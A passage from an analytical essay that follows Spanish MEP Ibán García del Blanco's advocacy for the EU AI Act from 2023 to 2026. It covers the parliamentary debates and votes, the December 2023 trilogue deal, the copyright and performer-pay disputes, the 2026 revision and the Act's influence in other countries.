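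The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is not binding. In it, Parliament asks the Commission for an additional legal framework on licensing and calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. If a provider did not fully meet the transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had used the works in question unless it could prove otherwise. For the singer in Seville, this presumption would matter more than a longer summary, because at present she has to show that the company used her recordings, although the company holds the evidence. The presumption would shift that burden to a company that had failed to disclose its sources, and if she won, the company would also pay her reasonable legal costs.

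In the resolution, Parliament responds to the trade-secret objection by arguing that merely naming the third-party content used does not reveal a trade secret under EU law. For records of web crawling, however, it calls for a balance between transparency and protecting confidential business information. It also says there is evidence of widespread copyright violations by AI providers but presents none, and it acknowledges that there is still little case law on training.

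Parliament went further than García del Blanco had in Madrid, where he thought guidance on the existing directive "should be more than enough". They were closer on payment for past uses. Parliament asked the Commission to examine compensation, though it rejected any global licence in return for a flat fee. They differed most on works made entirely by AI, which Parliament insisted should stay outside copyright. He had said in Madrid that he no longer opposed protecting such works and favoured a new legal category for the purpose.

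### Speaking for performers

García del Blanco is now general secretary of AEPO-ARTIS, an association whose members collect and distribute money for performers. Those members stand to gain from the payments he calls for.

On 2 September 2026, nine days after taking up the post, García del Blanco returned to Parliament for a meeting on culture and AI. According to AEPO-ARTIS, he called for transparent contracts and for licensing based on "demonstrable authorisation" (the association's paraphrase). It quoted him as saying that "being remunerated by AI companies is only one part of the equation" and that the revenue also had to be "fairly shared with the people whose work creates that value".

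García del Blanco had already dealt with similar issues in music streaming. He wrote the European Parliament's January 2024 resolution on the subject, which called for fairer pay for authors and performers, and in 2026 he cited streaming as a warning of what happens once an unfair business model is established. He had also asked the Commission to act against buyout contracts, in which creators sign away all their rights. He considered these contracts void under European law.

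In March 2024, García del Blanco directed his demands on AI mostly at developers, who he said should disclose what they had used and negotiate with rights holders. His 2026 demands also apply to record labels and producers, because a label can be a rights holder too and can license a catalogue to an AI company without paying the session musicians who played on it. Labels and producers had been on the same side as performers in the argument over transparency. AEPO-ARTIS's account of the meeting doesn't give a percentage for the performers' share or a method for dividing the money.

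## His public case for the law, June 2023 to March 2024

García del Blanco argued for the AI Act before the full Parliament in two short speeches. He gave the first on 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament adopted its negotiating position, and the second on 12 March 2024, the day before it approved the final text. His view of the law hardly changed, although Parliament had given up several of its demands in between.

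### The speech of June 2023

He called the occasion historic but said it had not come about by chance. In the European Parliament's record of the debate, he traced the law to the 2020 resolution on AI ethics, which he had drafted, and to the special committee on AI. To reassure the public, he said the EU had "done its homework" and produced a technically sound law that dealt with all the problems the use of AI could cause. He said the law put people at the centre and aimed for a fair distribution of the benefits, which he was sure would come. He also said the EU was trying to be "a compass" for other countries.

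Javier Zarzalejos, a Spaniard from the EPP, made much of the same case in the debate, saying that the law would offer security, make innovation easier and create trust. García del Blanco's promise of shared benefits was more typical of a Socialist, but little in the bill supported it. The bill regulated how companies build AI systems and how they treat the people affected, and it had no mechanism for distributing the profits.

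Axel Voss, who had also negotiated the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, had given Parliament a different verdict when he spoke earlier as the committee's rapporteur. He thanked his colleagues for the compromise but found the text unbalanced. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the Commission had promised an "ecosystem of excellence" (research, investment and skills) alongside an "ecosystem of trust" (rules). Voss said only the second was left, together with proposals often driven by fear, and asked how Europe was supposed to catch up with the world's leaders that way.

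He also had a list of practical demands:

- Technical standards had to be ready in time.
- Negotiators should remove overlaps and contradictions with other digital laws.
- The rules had to mean the same thing in every member state, which he thought the EU had failed to achieve with its data protection law.
- Developers needed better training data.
- Small firms and start-ups needed more exemptions, because compliance was expensive.

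His complaint about the missing ecosystem is a little unfair, since the EU pays for research through other programmes. Parliament's text also provided for regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test AI under a regulator's supervision before they sell it. The practical demands were more serious, and people could use them later to check whether the law was as sound as García del Blanco said.

### The deal of December 2023

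The trilogues began on the evening of Parliament's vote in June, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*. Spain took over the Council presidency in July, so Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the negotiations for the member states.

The final round opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. It ran for 22 hours, paused until Friday morning and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. Accounts of its total length differ. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, put it at 37 hours that night in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) and at 38 when he addressed Parliament in March 2024. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis (2023) counted 36 in El País.

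According to Agence Europe, Parliament largely got its way in the first half of the negotiation, on binding rules for the models behind services such as ChatGPT, while the Council had the upper hand in the second, on bans and security. The Council won exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, an exemption for military and defence uses, and an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Parliament kept some of its bans, including one on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. Companies could also keep a system in a listed area out of the high-risk category if they could show that it posed no significant risk.

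The order of the talks is consistent with negotiators trading concessions on AI models for concessions on camera surveillance, but the talks were held in private and neither side has described such a bargain.

Spain's presidency put García del Blanco in an odd position, because he was negotiating for Parliament with a representative of a government led by his own party. He later gave Spain much of the credit for the binding duties on AI models. But Carmela Troncoso, a Spanish privacy engineer at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told El País it was sad that Spain had been behind some of the law's most worrying proposals. Both could be right, since a government can want strict rules for AI companies and loose ones for its police. Unlike Troncoso, though, García del Blanco had a party interest in how the presidency was judged.

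No statement by García del Blanco from the days after the deal has been found. Some weeks or months earlier, he had told Santos Mayo that completing the law would be "a noteworthy turning point". The closest to a reaction is the account on estrelladura.eu, which credits the Spanish presidency with an "instrumental role" and the Spanish Socialists with a share in it through García del Blanco. It does not quote him or express any regret. It is also careless in places. It gives the maximum fine as 6.5 per cent of a company's annual profits, while the European Parliament's summary of the deal gives 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, a much larger sum for a company with thin profits.

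### The debate and vote of March 2024

The two lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The full Parliament debated it a month later.

García del Blanco spoke near the end of the main list. According to the European Parliament's record, he called the Act "the triumph of European democracy" after a complex process that had to bring together many ideological positions. He said it gave people confidence that their rights were protected and was also "friendly to innovation". He also said, as he had not in June, that the Act created the largest area of legal certainty in the world. Any operator anywhere, he said, would know exactly what the rules were and the consequences of breaking them. He called it "a day to congratulate ourselves" and said labour market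 reform and Europe's ability to compete as one bloc were debates for the future.

He mentioned no defeat in his short speech. Six months earlier he had cited the ban on live biometric surveillance as a sign of Parliament's caution, and he now did not mention the exceptions to it. Given the speech's length, the omission proves little by itself, but other supporters of the Act did include caveats. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens admitted that the law was weaker than Parliament had wished, though much better than "an AI Wild West". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, regretted that the negotiators had not obtained a ban on live biometric surveillance against the member states' wishes, and expected big technology companies to cope with the remaining bureaucracy more easily than small ones.

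Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a fellow Spanish Socialist, hoped that the Commission's new AI Office would be a first step towards a European agency that could penalise the technology giants. García del Blanco and his co-signatories had asked for an agency in 2022, but he did not bring it up.

Voss was harsher than in June. He said Europe was protecting "everything and everyone" and missing out on the value that innovation creates, and that it should take care not to become the world's parking-ticket office. He wanted the AI Office to clarify the Act's wording and publish guidelines as soon as possible. Voss, who had worked on the bill in the same committee, was directly challenging the claim of legal certainty.

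Others rejected the text because of what it allowed. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, said it would be better to come second than to signal that spying on citizens was acceptable. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independence politician, recalled that Spain had already spied on Catalans with Pegasus, a phone-hacking program, and asked how anyone could believe that governments wanted the exceptions in good faith.

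On 13 March Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that, the day before, many members had praised the victories of Parliament's negotiators. The EPP voted 153 to 1 in favour, with 4 abstentions, so Voss's criticism did not turn into opposition. The Left was the only group in which most of those voting rejected the Act, by 21 to 4.

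García del Blanco very probably voted for the Act. According to the European Parliament's totals, nobody in his group, the Socialists and Democrats, voted against it and one member abstained. Only two of Spain's 59 members did not vote. Given his speech, he is unlikely to have been the member who abstained or one of the two who did not vote. He was not among the eight members who added written statements to the record of the debate.

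In Amnesty International's *EU* (2024), a response to the vote, its adviser Mher Hakobyan disputed the claim that the law protects rights. He accepted that the first rules of their kind were a milestone, but said the EU had put the interests of industry and law enforcement before people's rights. Voss, who had in mind the costs for companies, thought the Act protected people too much. Hakobyan thought it protected them too little, and he was also thinking of the freedom left to the police. Because the two men were mostly talking about different parts of the law, their opposing criticisms do not show that the balance was right.

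### Rights, innovation and legal certainty since the vote

The Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Voss had demanded timely standards in June 2023. The Commission also wanted to extend some of the concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, which was close to another of his requests.

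The delay counts against García del Blanco's description of the law as technically sound, at least as a plan that companies and regulators could carry out on schedule. It is weaker evidence that the duties themselves are too heavy, because a reasonable rule can be impossible to follow before anyone has written the standard for it. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure what they cost a small firm or how well they protect a job applicant. A delay that helps the company also postpones the applicant's safeguards.

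The claim that the law would provide legal certainty has held up worst. Negotiators agreed on the revision on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the high-risk duties were due to start, and Parliament voted on the compromise in June, with less than seven weeks left. Until then, a company preparing for August could not be sure which date it had to meet. Spain was also still working on a national AI law, which La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a government presentation from late May, describes as a bill.

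The revision also tightened the Act by banning the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Gobierno de España's *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los ‘deepfakes’* (2026) presents the ban as a Spanish proposal. The 2024 text had dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for someone whose face appears in a fake nude image. García del Blanco had told Parliament in June 2023 that the law addressed all the problems AI could cause, but it had not adequately addressed this one, and legislators needed two more years to fix it. However, they could fix it by adding a line to an existing list of bans, which is a point in favour of having passed the law early.

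### Europe as a compass

Many in 2023 hoped that others would follow the EU. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, told the June debate that the Act was a chance to underline the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad, either because other governments copy them or because global companies find it cheaper to apply one standard everywhere. *EU agrees on landmark artificial intelligence rules* (Chan, 2023) reports that Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who coined the term, saw the Act as a possible example for other governments. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Socialist, had just spent a week in Washington, where she most often heard that the United States was lagging behind the EU.

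The United States did not copy the EU's law. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to notify the government of AI developments posing serious risks to national security, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes the technology and contains no penalties.

South Korea is the best evidence for García del Blanco's view of the Act as a compass. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's Act, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and requires labels on AI-generated content. But South Korea seems to have adopted the idea of sorting AI by risk without most of the force behind it, since its law has no comparable list of banned practices and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly €20,000.

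The EU offered others a guide to regulating AI, but it also followed the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in defining it. Dragoş Tudorache told Parliament in June 2023 that its definition of AI matched the OECD's so that democracies could start from common terms.

Colorado came closer to the EU's model than most. In May 2024 it passed a law with duties for both developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including impact assessments. Its legislature postponed those duties in August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the same delay for Europe.
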